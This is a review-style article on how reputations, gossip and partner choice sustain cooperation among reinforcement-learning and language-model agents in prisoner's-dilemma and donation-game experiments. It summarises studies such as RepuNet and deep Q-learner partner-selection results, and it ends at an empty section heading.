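# Reputation and partner choice among reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

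## Why would a reputation restrain an agent?

A reputation is a judgement that others form of an agent from its past conduct or from what they hear about it. People have long used reputations to decide whom to trade with, lend to or hire, and designers of software agents hope to use them the same way. An agent that buys, sells or negotiates for someone will meet counterparts it does not know, and some of them could gain by cheating it. Courts are of limited help because, as Jøsang and Ismail (2002) point out in *The Beta Reputation System*, it is often unclear which jurisdiction applies to online trade, and a lawsuit often costs more than the contract is worth.

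An agent's *record* is the list of its past acts that others can see. Its *reputation* is the score, label or opinion in words that others derive from the record or from reports. A *reputation system* is the set of rules for collecting reports, combining them and showing the result. The artificial agents in the experiments are either *reinforcement learners*, which learn by trial and error to collect more reward, or *language-model agents*, which are large language models with a role, a memory and a list of actions to choose from. Most of the theory is older than both kinds of agent and comes from game theory and evolutionary biology, where it was mainly about people and animals.

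### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by exploiting the others, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) define the payoffs with two numbers, b and c, where b is larger than c. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoff is as follows.

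| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
| Defect | b = 3 | 0 |

A player earns c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both defect, each earns 0, although each would have earned 2 if both had cooperated. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) give a more general definition, without b and c, in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. A player must earn more from exploiting the other than from mutual cooperation, more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and at least as much from mutual defection as from being exploited. They also require that two players earn more by steady cooperation than by taking turns exploiting each other.

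The *donation game* is one half of this exchange. One agent, the donor, chooses whether to give up c so that the other agent, the recipient, gains the benefit b, and the recipient makes no choice. Two donation games between the same pair, one in each direction, make up a prisoner's dilemma. Theorists of reputation prefer the donation game because it separates giving from receiving. A donor may never meet that recipient again, in which case any return has to come from someone else.

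### Direct and indirect reciprocity

*Direct reciprocity* means helping those who have helped you. It requires the same two agents to meet repeatedly, so that each can respond to the other's last move. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when such behaviour is stable among reinforcement learners. Let c be what a player gives up by cooperating, b what the other player gains, and w the chance of another round. Under the strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. A player gains nothing by deviating from it if w exceeds c/b. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player cooperates after any round in which both made the same move and defects otherwise. For this strategy, w must exceed c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are one third and one half. Win-stay, lose-shift needs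 a higher chance of another round, but it copes better with accidental defections because a pair returns to cooperating after both defect.

Their formulas use a discount factor where this account uses w. The discount factor is the weight a learner gives to next round's reward relative to this round's. It is interchangeable with w here because a reward weighted at 80 per cent adds the same amount to the expected total as one that arrives with a probability of 80 per cent.

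*Indirect reciprocity* means helping those who have helped others. If Ann refuses to help Bob and Carol hears of it, Carol refuses to help Ann, whether or not Ann and Bob ever meet again. The mechanism therefore suits large populations of strangers, but it depends on information and on some agreement about which acts deserve a bad reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* splits a social norm into an action rule (how to treat agents with good and bad reputations) and an assessment rule, called the *assessment norm* below (how an act changes the reputation of the agent who did it).

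### When does helping pay?

Suppose that in every round each agent is donor once and recipient once, with different partners, and that another round follows with probability w. Donors help everyone, including agents they know nothing about, except those they know refused to help in the previous round. A donor learns of such a refusal with probability q. Should a selfish agent help when it is the donor?

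Refusing saves c at once. The price comes later: if there is a next round, and if the donor in that round knows of the refusal, the agent goes without the benefit b. The expected loss is therefore w times q times b, and helping pays when

w × q × b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, the left side is 2.4q, so q must exceed 1/2.4, or about 0.42. If 90 per cent of refusals become known, an agent that refuses saves 1 and loses 2.16 on average. If only 20 per cent become known, it loses 0.48 on average, so a selfish agent refuses. The threshold is the same for an agent that refuses in every round instead of once. That agent saves c each round and loses q times b in every round after the first, and comparing the two totals gives the same inequality. Geng and colleagues derive it for reinforcement learners, again with the discount factor in place of w.

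A designer can raise q by publishing records and raise w by making identities hard to discard. The formula also rests on questionable assumptions, including that others reward helpfulness. In bargaining, a reputation for never yielding may be more profitable, and the condition can then reverse.

The argument also assumes that other donors act on reputations. If nobody helps anybody, a good reputation brings no benefit, and an agent that helps loses c. Universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium (a state in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone) however large w and q are. Anastassacos and colleagues compare the result to a stag hunt, a game in which both joint cooperation and joint defection are stable and the difficulty is to reach the better one. As a rough estimate, if only a share p of donors withhold help from known refusers and the rest ignore reputation, the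 expected loss from refusing shrinks to p × w × q × b. In the example with q = 0.9, p must exceed 1/2.16, so nearly half of the donors must act on reputations before a selfish agent has reason to protect its own.

### Refusing a bad agent

The discussion so far has treated all refusals alike. But donors enforce cooperation by refusing to help, so an assessment norm must specify how refusing affects a donor's own reputation. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) sets out the standard answers, three of which matter here.

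| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good agent | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good agent | bad | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad agent | **bad** | **good** | **good** |
| Helps a bad agent | good | good | bad |

*Image scoring* judges an agent by whether it helps, regardless of whom it helps or refuses. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes the original version, by Nowak and Sigmund, in which an agent gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal; simpler models keep only the latest act. A donor who refuses a known cheat therefore looks the same in the record as a cheat. In the running example, with q = 0.9, a donor who refuses the cheat saves 1 but loses 2.16 in help from others, which leaves it 1.16 worse off than if it had helped. The same inequality makes helping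 worthwhile whether the recipient is good or bad. A selfish agent will then help everybody, and once enough agents do that, a cheat no longer loses anything by cheating.

Models differ on how much cooperation survives under image scoring. Morsky and colleagues state that it leads to a population that only defects. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated image scoring and found cycles, with cooperation in about 52 per cent of interactions on average. Random mutation kept bringing lost strategies back in his simulation, which may account for the difference. Neither result supports relying on image scoring alone. The condition that Geng and colleagues derive does hold under image scoring, but only because they fixed in advance that agents refuse bad recipients, so their learners had to decide only how to treat good ones.

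*Simple standing* removes the penalty for refusing a bad agent, and it also excuses helping one. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) proposed a stricter rule, *stern judging*, which gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps a bad agent, including agents that help everyone. Under simple standing, a donor that refuses a cheat already saves c and keeps its good reputation. Stern judging strengthens the pressure to punish because the donor would also lose that reputation by helping.

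Under both norms, observers need more information. To judge a refusal, an observer has to know the recipient's reputation at the time. Observers who form their opinions privately may disagree about the recipient and hence about the donor. Morsky and colleagues note that such disagreements can undermine reputations and the cooperation that depends on them.

### Leaving instead of retaliating

In the cases above, the donor has to deal with whomever it meets. *Partner choice*, the freedom to decide whom to deal with and when to leave, lets an agent punish others by excluding them. Instead of staying in a bad relationship and retaliating, the agent can leave and cooperate with someone else. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) studies a simple version of this among learning agents, a rule called out-for-tat, under which a pair stays together if and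 only if both cooperated.

How much an agent loses by being excluded depends on what it finds next. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) examines the least favourable case, in which new partners know nothing about each other's past. A cheat can then defect, leave before the other retaliates, and do the same to the next partner, so no equilibrium exists in which everyone cooperates from the first round of every partnership. Stable cooperation needs an opening period of mutual defection, which the literature calls trust-building, so that agents lose out by starting over.

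Even under these conditions, cooperation in Graser and colleagues' evolutionary simulations was 42 per cent higher with the option to leave than without it, averaged over a range of benefits and continuation probabilities. They warn against reading much into the exact figure, since it depends on the range they chose, but cooperation was at least as high with the option at every setting they tried. Part of the reason is sorting, as cooperators who leave defectors and stay with one another end up mostly among other cooperators.

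Partner choice also avoids the weakness of image scoring. An agent that can look for a recipient with a good record never has to punish one with a bad record by refusing to help, which would damage the agent's own record. When Roberts let donors search their group of 100 for someone with a positive score, cooperation rose from 52 to 96 per cent. A version of the standing norm reached 85 per cent with random pairing and 96 with choice, so once agents could choose, the extra information that standing requires made almost no difference. Cooperation with partner choice was lower in groups of four (71 per cent), where donors had few recipients to choose from, and when choosiness itself had to evolve (88 per cent). These figures, like those of Graser and colleagues, come from populations in which successful strategies multiply, so they do not show that an agent learning from its own experience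 would arrive at the same behaviour.

### Turning reports into a score

Good and bad are coarse labels, and practical systems mostly use numbers. A common way of computing one is the beta reputation formula of Jøsang and Ismail:

score = (good reports + 1) / (all reports + 2).

An agent with seven good reports and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. A newcomer with no reports scores 1/2, which is neutral. The formula adds 1 to the number of good reports and 2 to the total, as if every agent had started with one good and one bad report, so a single good report gives a score of 2/3 instead of a perfect score. The statistical justification is that the formula gives the expected probability of good conduct next time, if every probability between 0 and 1 is treated as equally likely at the start. The formula is named after the beta distribution, which describes the remaining uncertainty about that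 probability.

Old reports may mislead when agents change, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply a report's weight by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time a newer report arrives. With a factor of 0.5, each report counts half as much as the next one. For the same eight reports, the score then drops from 0.8 to about 0.50 if the bad report is the latest, and to about 0.75 if it is the oldest.

The condition derived above assumed that one refusal turns a good reputation into a bad one, but a score need not change that much. An agent with 98 good reports and no bad ones has a score of 0.99, and without forgetting it could collect 41 bad reports in a row before falling below 0.7. If partners deal with everyone above 0.7, they will still deal with that agent after its first 41 refusals, which gives it an incentive to abuse the trust it has built up. Forgetting makes a recent offence count for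 more, but it also lets an agent wait for an old one to fade.

### How the two kinds of agent come to act on a reputation

A Q-learner, a common type of reinforcement learner, keeps a table that estimates the total future reward for taking each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random. After each round it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of its new situation. In the simplest case the situation is the partner's reputation, good or bad, and the learner can end up with any of the four action rules that *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* lists: help everyone, help no one, help only the good, or help only the bad. It starts with no information about what the labels mean. To learn that its own reputation matters, it should also observe its own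 label, as the learners of Geng and colleagues do, because otherwise the situation after a refusal looks no worse than the situation after helping. With b = 3, c = 1, a discount factor of 0.8 and q = 0.9, in a population that already rewards good reputations, helping a good partner is worth 10 by their formulas. Refusing brings 3 now instead of 2, but leaves the learner with a bad label in a situation worth 7.3 instead of 10, for a total of 3 + 0.8 × 7.3 = 8.84. The learner does not calculate these values in advance, and its estimates settle near them only after it has refused often enough and experienced the consequences.

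A language-model agent usually doesn't learn in this sense during a game, because its parameters stay fixed. The experimenter's program writes the rules, the agent's role and the partner's reputation into a prompt, then reads an action from the model's reply. If the prompt says that a partner refused help in four of the last five rounds, the effect on the action depends on what the model learned in training, both from human writing, where such a history is commonly a reason for caution, and from later training on preferred answers. The model may write out a calculation of the payoffs before it answers, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it does, or that the action follows from the calculation. The agent's memory is also text, so a reputation left out of the prompt has no effect. The agent's own reputation can restrain it only if the prompt states or suggests that later partners will see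 what it does. Such an agent can respond to a reputation in its first encounter, whereas a Q-learner needs many rounds of experience, but rewording the prompt may also change the agent's behavior even when b, c, w and q stay the same.

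## Do learning agents cooperate when they can choose their partners?

In the evolutionary simulations of Roberts and of Graser and colleagues, partner choice raised cooperation because successful strategies multiplied. A learning agent instead has to find out by trial and error whom to choose and how to treat them, while every other agent is doing the same. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) showed that such agents can move from general defection to cooperation. The later experiments with reinforcement learners build on this work.

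### Picking a partner by its last move

The population had 20 agents. In every round, each agent picked another agent and played one prisoner's dilemma with it. The other agent could not refuse, and any number of agents could pick the same partner. Each agent therefore played the game it had started, plus one for every agent that picked it. Before choosing, an agent saw only the last move of every other agent, cooperate or defect. It received no separate reward for choosing well, only the payoffs from the games.

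Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator 0. These are the payoffs of the earlier example, with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for each player in every outcome. The extra point matters because agents play different numbers of games, and it ensures that no game lowers an agent's total score. With the original payoffs, a cooperator would lose a point every time an exploiter picked it.

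The agents were deep Q-learners, which use a neural network to estimate the values that a simple Q-learner keeps in a table. Each agent had one network for choosing partners and another for choosing moves. About one in ten partner choices and one in twenty moves were random, so that the agents kept exploring.

The network that chose moves received only the partner's last move as input, so it could learn four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move, or do the opposite. Copying is usually called *tit for tat*. A tit-for-tat player normally copies what its partner did to it, but here the partner may have made its last move against any player, so the strategy amounts to indirect reciprocity under image scoring.

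### From defection to cooperation

When paired at random, the agents soon learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose their partners, they also defected at first, but the population then went through further phases, which Anastassacos and colleagues traced over 14 runs.

For about 2,500 episodes (an episode is a series of rounds, after which the agents update their networks), nearly all agents learned to defect. They had not yet learned which partners to pick. As long as others pick at random, a good record brings no extra games, and defecting earns more reward.

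The agents then learned to pick partners that had just cooperated and exploit them, so partner choice at first made exploitation more common. But it also gave cooperators many more games than defectors, and some of those games ended in mutual cooperation through exploration.

From about episode 5,000, exploitation fell steeply as agents learned to defect against partners that had just defected. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and about 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. The population stabilised after about 15,000 episodes, with most agents playing tit for tat and a large majority of games ending in mutual cooperation.

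This outcome depended on how often the agents explored by making random moves. With more exploration, the population went through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative, and with too little it never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes.

### Why tit for tat was needed

Choosing cooperators as partners does not deter exploiters, because exploiters choose cooperators too. Exploitation was unprofitable because some agents with good records retaliated. An agent that always cooperates has the same record as a tit-for-tat agent that has just cooperated, so an exploiter could not tell which agents would retaliate.

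A rough calculation gives the share of retaliators needed to make defecting less profitable than cooperating. Suppose a share t of the agents with good records play tit for tat and the rest always cooperate. A habitual defector earns 1 against tit-for-tat players and 4 against unconditional cooperators, or 4 − 3t on average. A cooperator earns 3 from the same partners, so defecting earns less once t exceeds one third. If exploiting a cooperator earned 5 instead of 4, t would have to exceed one half. The calculation leaves out invitations from other agents, which favour cooperators and would lower both thresholds.

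However, others picked a tit-for-tat agent less often after it had defected against a defector, the same penalty for retaliation seen in image scoring. Unlike Roberts's donors, these agents could not avoid the penalty by passing over bad partners, because anyone could pick them. Agents that always cooperated avoided the penalty but still benefited from others' retaliation, and they earned the most in the third phase.

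Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation would not emerge without tit for tat. They infer this from the order of events and each strategy's payoff, rather than from a run in which agents could not learn tit for tat. The calculation above supports their conclusion, at least for a population in which no agent can refuse a game.

### Adding punishment

One way to spare retaliators this loss is to let them punish without defecting. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) tested this with populations of five deep Q-learners. Each agent picked a partner at the start of an episode and kept it for ten rounds. After every round, an agent could punish its partner (*direct punishment*), or an outsider could do so (*third-party punishment*). Some populations had one kind of punishment and others had both, and each version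 was also run with random pairing.

The agents chose partners based on a public score. It rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and it fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. Dasgupta and Musolesi set these values themselves. The next section discusses whether agents can learn such a rule.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points and its target lost 3, but the punisher received compensation if the target was a defector. When the compensation was 7 points, a net loss of 3 for the punisher, the agents did not learn to punish and no population converged to cooperation, with or without partner choice. When it was 12 points, a net gain of 2, every population converged to cooperation. A better score and the invitations it might bring evidently did not make up for a loss of 3 points.

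This seems to conflict with the 2019 experiment, in which partner choice was enough to produce cooperation without any separate punishment. The designs differ in too many ways to say which difference is responsible. One possible explanation is the length of the partnerships. A defector could exploit its partner for ten rounds before anyone could choose again, which delayed the loss of future partners.

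When punishing defectors was profitable, partner choice added comparatively little. Populations with direct punishment and random pairing went through small cycles of free-riding and punishment, which partner choice smoothed out. With third-party punishment, partner choice slightly slowed learning. Populations with both kinds of punishment were the most cooperative but earned the lowest total reward, because their agents kept punishing cooperators. Populations that combined direct punishment with partner choice earned the highest total reward.

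### Learning when to leave

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, studied a much weaker form of choice than choosing from a whole population, which requires information about everyone in it. They paired 20 Q-learners at random and let either partner leave before each new round. If one left, both went into a pool and were paired at random, possibly with each other again. Each agent saw only its current partner's last move. The payoffs were those of the 2019 experiment, except that an agent received 5 for exploiting a cooperator.

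The agents again learned to defect first, which took about 500 episodes. They then learned when to leave, well before they learned to cooperate. Leung and Turrini argue that leaving is easier to learn because staying with a cooperator is always good and leaving a defector does no harm, whereas cooperating exposes an agent to exploitation. The most common rule was a one-sided form of out-for-tat, in which an agent considers only its partner's last move. Many other agents always stayed.

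Cooperators that left defectors eventually met one another and stayed together. Defectors could no longer exploit the same partner round after round, and both tit for tat and unconditional cooperation became more common. In the longest runs, of 200,000 episodes, cooperation levelled off at about 85 per cent. When Leung and Turrini imposed out-for-tat on all agents, more than 80 per cent chose to cooperate by the end of training and defection fell sooner. Letting agents learn other rules therefore delayed cooperation but did little to reduce its final level.

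The result may depend on how the agents explored. In this experiment an agent made fewer random choices as the differences between the estimated values of its options grew, which helped good pairs stay together. Leung and Turrini caution that good pairs might not stay together if agents make random choices at a fixed rate, as the 2019 agents did.

Agents in this design could see a new partner's last move. The strangers in the model of Graser and colleagues could not, and they needed an opening period of mutual defection. In 2026, Russell, Leung and Turrini found that reinforcement learners can learn this opening period without instruction. Their agents learned to defect in first encounters and to stay regardless of what the partner did. In later rounds, they played tit for tat and left partners who defected.

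All of these agents played in pairs. Cooperation is harder to sustain when an agent has many neighbours in a network, because a cooperator surrounded by defectors does badly and defection spreads quickly. Fan, Leung and Turrini, in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, report that full cooperation is possible in such networks too if agents learn whom to link with while they learn how to play.

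### How much do agents have to see?

In the 2019 experiment, every agent's last move was public. Few real markets are so transparent, so *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this information is necessary. The payoffs and the choice of partners stayed the same, but each agent remembered only what others had last done to it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent when only the agent that chose the partner updated its estimate of the other as a partner, and rose to just over 40 per cent when both agents did.

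In a further experiment, agents could consult the public record with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.3, mutual cooperation stabilised at around 85 per cent, and higher probabilities mainly made the agents learn faster. The condition in the previous section gives a threshold of one third for b = 3, c = 1 and w close to 1. This is close to 0.3, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since these agents also had their own memories and could choose their partners.

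Another version had no public record. Instead, one randomly chosen bystander watched each game and remembered both moves. Mutual cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in a population of 30. It fell to about 85 per cent with 50 agents, but adding a second bystander restored the higher rate.

The difference was partly in how widely agents looked for partners. Agents that relied on their own experience picked an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, and they suffered when a familiar partner changed its strategy. With bystanders, the average was 4.26. A record can therefore have large gaps and still support cooperation, but everything the bystanders remembered was true. Gossip can be false, and a later section covers false reports.

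Less is known about how the payoffs affect cooperation. Leung and colleagues leave changes to the rewards for future work. Among these experiments, only Dasgupta and Musolesi's comparison tests the effect directly. In it, a 5-point difference in the reward for punishing a defector determined whether cooperation emerged.

### RepuNet: reputations in words

Language-model agents can exchange opinions in words, whereas the reinforcement learners above judged one another by a single move or a number. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which 20 language-model agents write reputations, gossip and decide whom to stay in contact with. The model carries out each of these steps in response to prompts, without a fixed formula.

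After an encounter, each agent writes or revises an opinion of its partner, consisting of a short description and a score between −1 and 1. The agent is prompted to assess the partner's trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence. It also writes a reputation for itself, meaning how it believes others see it.

Next, the agent decides whether to tell another agent about the encounter, and if so, which one. To rate the story's credibility on a five-point scale, the listener considers the teller's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip it found credible. It then revises its opinion of the agent the story is about.

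Finally, an agent that has formed or revised an opinion of another agent decides whether to have a link to it. A link from Ann to Bob means that Ann is willing to deal with Bob in future. Ann can create, keep or cut the link after an encounter with Bob, but she can only keep or cut it after hearing gossip about him, because agents do not form links with others they have never met.

Ren and colleagues ran the system in three scenarios. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with Leung and Turrini's payoffs. The second was a voluntary energy-saving programme that benefits the community but inconveniences those who join; agents talked to each other and could change their decision every five rounds. The third was an investment game in which a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds, an investor hands over money, the money doubles, and the trustee either keeps to the proposal or takes more.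 In each scenario, the prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic or public-spirited.

The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with five runs per scenario. The table gives the average cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations, no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
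| Gossip, no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The full RepuNet system had a large effect with more than one model. In the prisoner's dilemma, it raised cooperation from 10 to 95 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3 plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models are small or older, so current ones may behave differently with and without RepuNet.

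Adding gossip to reputations raised cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as the runs differed from one another. This may be partly because the agents rarely warned each other. In the energy scenario, about 90 per cent of gossip was positive. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 per cent when they removed reputations, but their figures show this only where gossip was also missing. With gossip but no reputations, cooperation was intermediate and very uneven, especially in the investment game.

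None of these versions removes link-cutting alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from partner choice. Measuring that would require a version in which agents write reputations but cannot leave anyone. Writing reputations may well have its own effect, because after every encounter an agent had to assess its own trustworthiness and inclination to cooperate. Such a prompt may serve as a hint to a language model about how to behave, even if no partner would ever cut a link.

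### Did exclusion reform the exploiters?

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, most exploiters stopped defecting. The same agents remained in the population throughout, so the number of defectors could fall only if individual agents changed their behavior, whereas in an evolutionary simulation the defectors might have left no descendants. In the run that Leung and Turrini describe in detail, 2 of the 20 agents were still defectors at the end. Late in training, the remaining defectors made most of the decisions to leave.

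Exclusion was only part of the reason the exploiters began to cooperate. Neither experiment could isolate an agent completely. An exploiter in the 2019 experiment could still pick a victim every round, and one whose partner left it in Leung and Turrini's experiment went straight back into the pool. Retaliation by tit-for-tat agents caused much of the change. The exploiters also changed because they were still learning. If an agent's parameters are fixed and it always defects, losing partners will not change its behavior, and partner choice can at best keep other agents away from it.

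The agents in RepuNet had fixed parameters, but they could respond to their prompts. Ren and colleagues do not report separate cooperation rates for the self-interested and the altruistic agents. In the energy scenario, however, every agent decided for itself whether to join, and losing links could not remove it from the count. If 85 per cent of the 20 agents took part, at least seven of the 17 participants must therefore have been self-interested.

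The prisoner's dilemma result is harder to interpret. If isolated defectors played fewer games, their absence may partly explain the 93 per cent rate. In Ren and colleagues' snapshots of the network from one of the five runs, agents with high reputations form a dense cluster and those with low reputations sit outside it. Some isolation therefore accompanied the reform.

The self-interested agents may also have needed little reform. They were self-interested only because a few sentences in the prompt described them that way, and the model did not follow such descriptions very closely. Without RepuNet, the cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 9 per cent, so if all agents played equally often, even the altruistic half cooperated in at most 18 per cent of their games. A model that had learned during training to profit from exploitation might be much harder to change.

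### Did any agent learn to look like a good partner?

Partner choice can also reward agents that only appear cooperative. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that when an agent's record consists of a single move, the agent could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then exploit that partner. They add that the 2019 experiment did not explore this.

With the 2019 payoffs, alternating between defection and cooperation beats steady cooperation only against partners that do not retaliate. Against tit-for-tat agents, an agent that alternates earns 4 points when it defects and 0 in the next round, when it has to cooperate with a defecting partner to repair its record. It averages 2 points per round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Against agents that always cooperate, it would earn 4 and then 3, an average of 3.5.

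In any case, the 2019 agents could not have learned to cooperate when their record was bad and defect when it was good, because their networks did not receive the agent's own last move as input. The same is true of the learners in the experiments by Leung and Turrini and by Leung and colleagues. As the previous section explained, this omission also makes the penalty for defecting harder to learn, and it remains unclear how the agents overcame that difficulty.

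Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents did see their own last move, and when choosing partners they saw everyone's score, including their own, so they were better placed to manage their reputations. But the measures Dasgupta and Musolesi define are totals and percentages for the whole population, so a single agent managing its reputation would not stand out.

In RepuNet, agents that cooperated more had better reputations on average over the last ten rounds in all three scenarios. This correlation would not reveal an agent that cooperated with most partners and cheated a few. Each agent also keeps a written estimate of how others see it, which it could use to judge when it could defect without losing its good reputation. Ren and colleagues do not report whether any agent did this.

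## Can reinforcement learners work out a reputation norm for themselves?

Agents in the partner-choice experiments either saw each other's moves directly or relied on a score whose values the experimenters had set. Without such help, a population has to agree on which acts earn which label and how to treat agents with each label. Agents that learn independently have little reason to start doing either. While others ignore labels, a good one brings no benefit, so agents don't try to earn it, and they lose nothing by assigning labels carelessly. The labels then carry little information, so agents gain little by reading them. Independent learners can therefore easily end up ignoring reputations.

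### A good norm was not enough

In 2021, Anastassacos and colleagues tested how easily reinforcement learners learn to use reputation labels. A central program labelled every agent by a fixed norm called stern judging, under which an agent earns a good label by helping good agents and refusing bad ones. Ten Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs and had only to learn how to treat each label. When the benefit of cooperation was five times the cost, stern judging led to hardly more cooperation than a norm that labelled everyone bad regardless of what they did. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful others, predict about 70 per cent cooperation in the same situation. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, the learners reached only about 40 per cent.

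Universal defection remains an equilibrium even under a good norm. Anastassacos and colleagues add that agents behave erratically early in training, so a label at that stage poorly predicts what its holder will do. The design may also have contributed. The learners apparently saw only their partner's label, while those of Geng and colleagues also see their own. An agent that can't see its own label has more difficulty learning how a refusal hurts it.

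### Planting reciprocators and rewarding introspection

The 2021 study tested two remedies, both with the benefit of cooperation set at five times its cost. In one, the experimenters replaced some learners with fixed agents that cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Cooperation rose abruptly once these agents made up 20 per cent of the population. The remaining learners adopted the same rule rather than learning to help everyone, because stern judging penalises cooperation with bad partners.

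The figure of 20 per cent agrees with the inequality p × w × q × b > c from the first section, where p is the share of agents that act on reputations. Labels were public and almost free of errors, and another round nearly always followed, so w and q were close to 1 and p has to exceed roughly c/b, or one fifth. In a group of ten, a learner meets a fixed agent in one of nine encounters (0.11) if there is one such agent, which is below the threshold, and in two of nine (0.22) if there are two, which is just above it. This is only a rough check, and the seeding experiments used a single ratio of benefit to cost, so they can't show whether the threshold changes with that ratio as the formula predicts.

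The other remedy changed the reward so that part of it came from an imaginary game between the agent and a copy of itself. Anastassacos and colleagues call this introspection. If the copy makes the same move as the agent, cooperating earns b − c = 4 in the imaginary game and defecting earns 0. Cooperation is then the better move once the imaginary game makes up more than a fifth of the reward, whether or not agents look at labels. Much of the resulting cooperation may therefore have had little to do with reputation.

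Even so, introspection alone produced at most 75 per cent cooperation. Nearly 90 per cent of the learned strategies depended on labels, but the agents disagreed about what the labels meant. Some helped agents labelled good and refused those labelled bad, and others did the reverse. Either convention works under stern judging if everyone adopts it. If all agents help those labelled bad, everyone keeps a bad label and everyone gets help. Fixed agents lead the others to settle on one convention, and with introspection added, fixing 5 per cent of the agents was enough for at least 90 per cent cooperation.

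In the hardest version, the agents also had to learn the norm. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labelled both players, for no reward. Without help, the learners did not learn to cooperate. When half of the population were fixed agents, the learners cooperated 30 per cent of the time, and adding introspection raised this to 80 per cent. In about three quarters of cases they settled on image scoring, which labels an agent by its act alone. Anastassacos and colleagues consider this outcome stable. There is reason to doubt this, because image scoring penalises agents for refusing bad ones, and the fixed half of this population kept refusing them regardless of the penalty.

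### Cooperation that leaves a minority out

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, again imposed the norm on the agents, but asked who benefits from it. They divided 50 Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5 that differed only in group membership. An agent saw its partner's label and whether the partner belonged to its own group. Each norm had one rule for acts towards an agent's own group and one for acts towards the other group. There were 16 possible rules for each, giving 256 norms.

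Each of their learners credited any help it received to its own most recent act as a donor. If a learner refused to help someone and the next donor then refused to help it, the learner lowered its estimate of the value of refusing.

Before training any agents, Smit and Santos calculated which combinations of norm and behaviour are stable when the benefit is five times the cost. If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members. The inequality above suggests why. With a minority of 10 per cent, the next donor a minority agent meets belongs to its own group about one time in ten, so an agent that refuses to help saves 1 and loses only about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The majority doesn't depend on the minority in this way. Under some norms that judge the two kinds of act differently, majority agents help only each other and minority agents help nobody. About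 81 per cent of encounters are then between two majority agents, so the overall cooperation rate would be around 80 per cent even though no minority agent receives help.

A designer who monitors only the cooperation rate would miss this, so Smit and Santos also report fairness, the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. A norm can do well on both measures without treating both groups identically. The best norms used either stern judging or simple standing for acts within a group, and either of the same two rules for acts towards the other group. Image scoring destroyed cooperation when used for acts within a group, but did little harm when used only for acts towards the other group, with one of the two better rules covering acts within the group.

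Fewer norms worked when the agents actually had to learn. Even when the benefit of helping was ten times the cost, some norms that should have supported fair cooperation failed to produce it, while stern judging and its close variants lost very little. At lower benefits, success under stern judging depended heavily on how many agents began training with a preference for helping good agents of either group, so these learners needed a head start, as the 2021 learners did.

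### Learned ratings with a built-in reward

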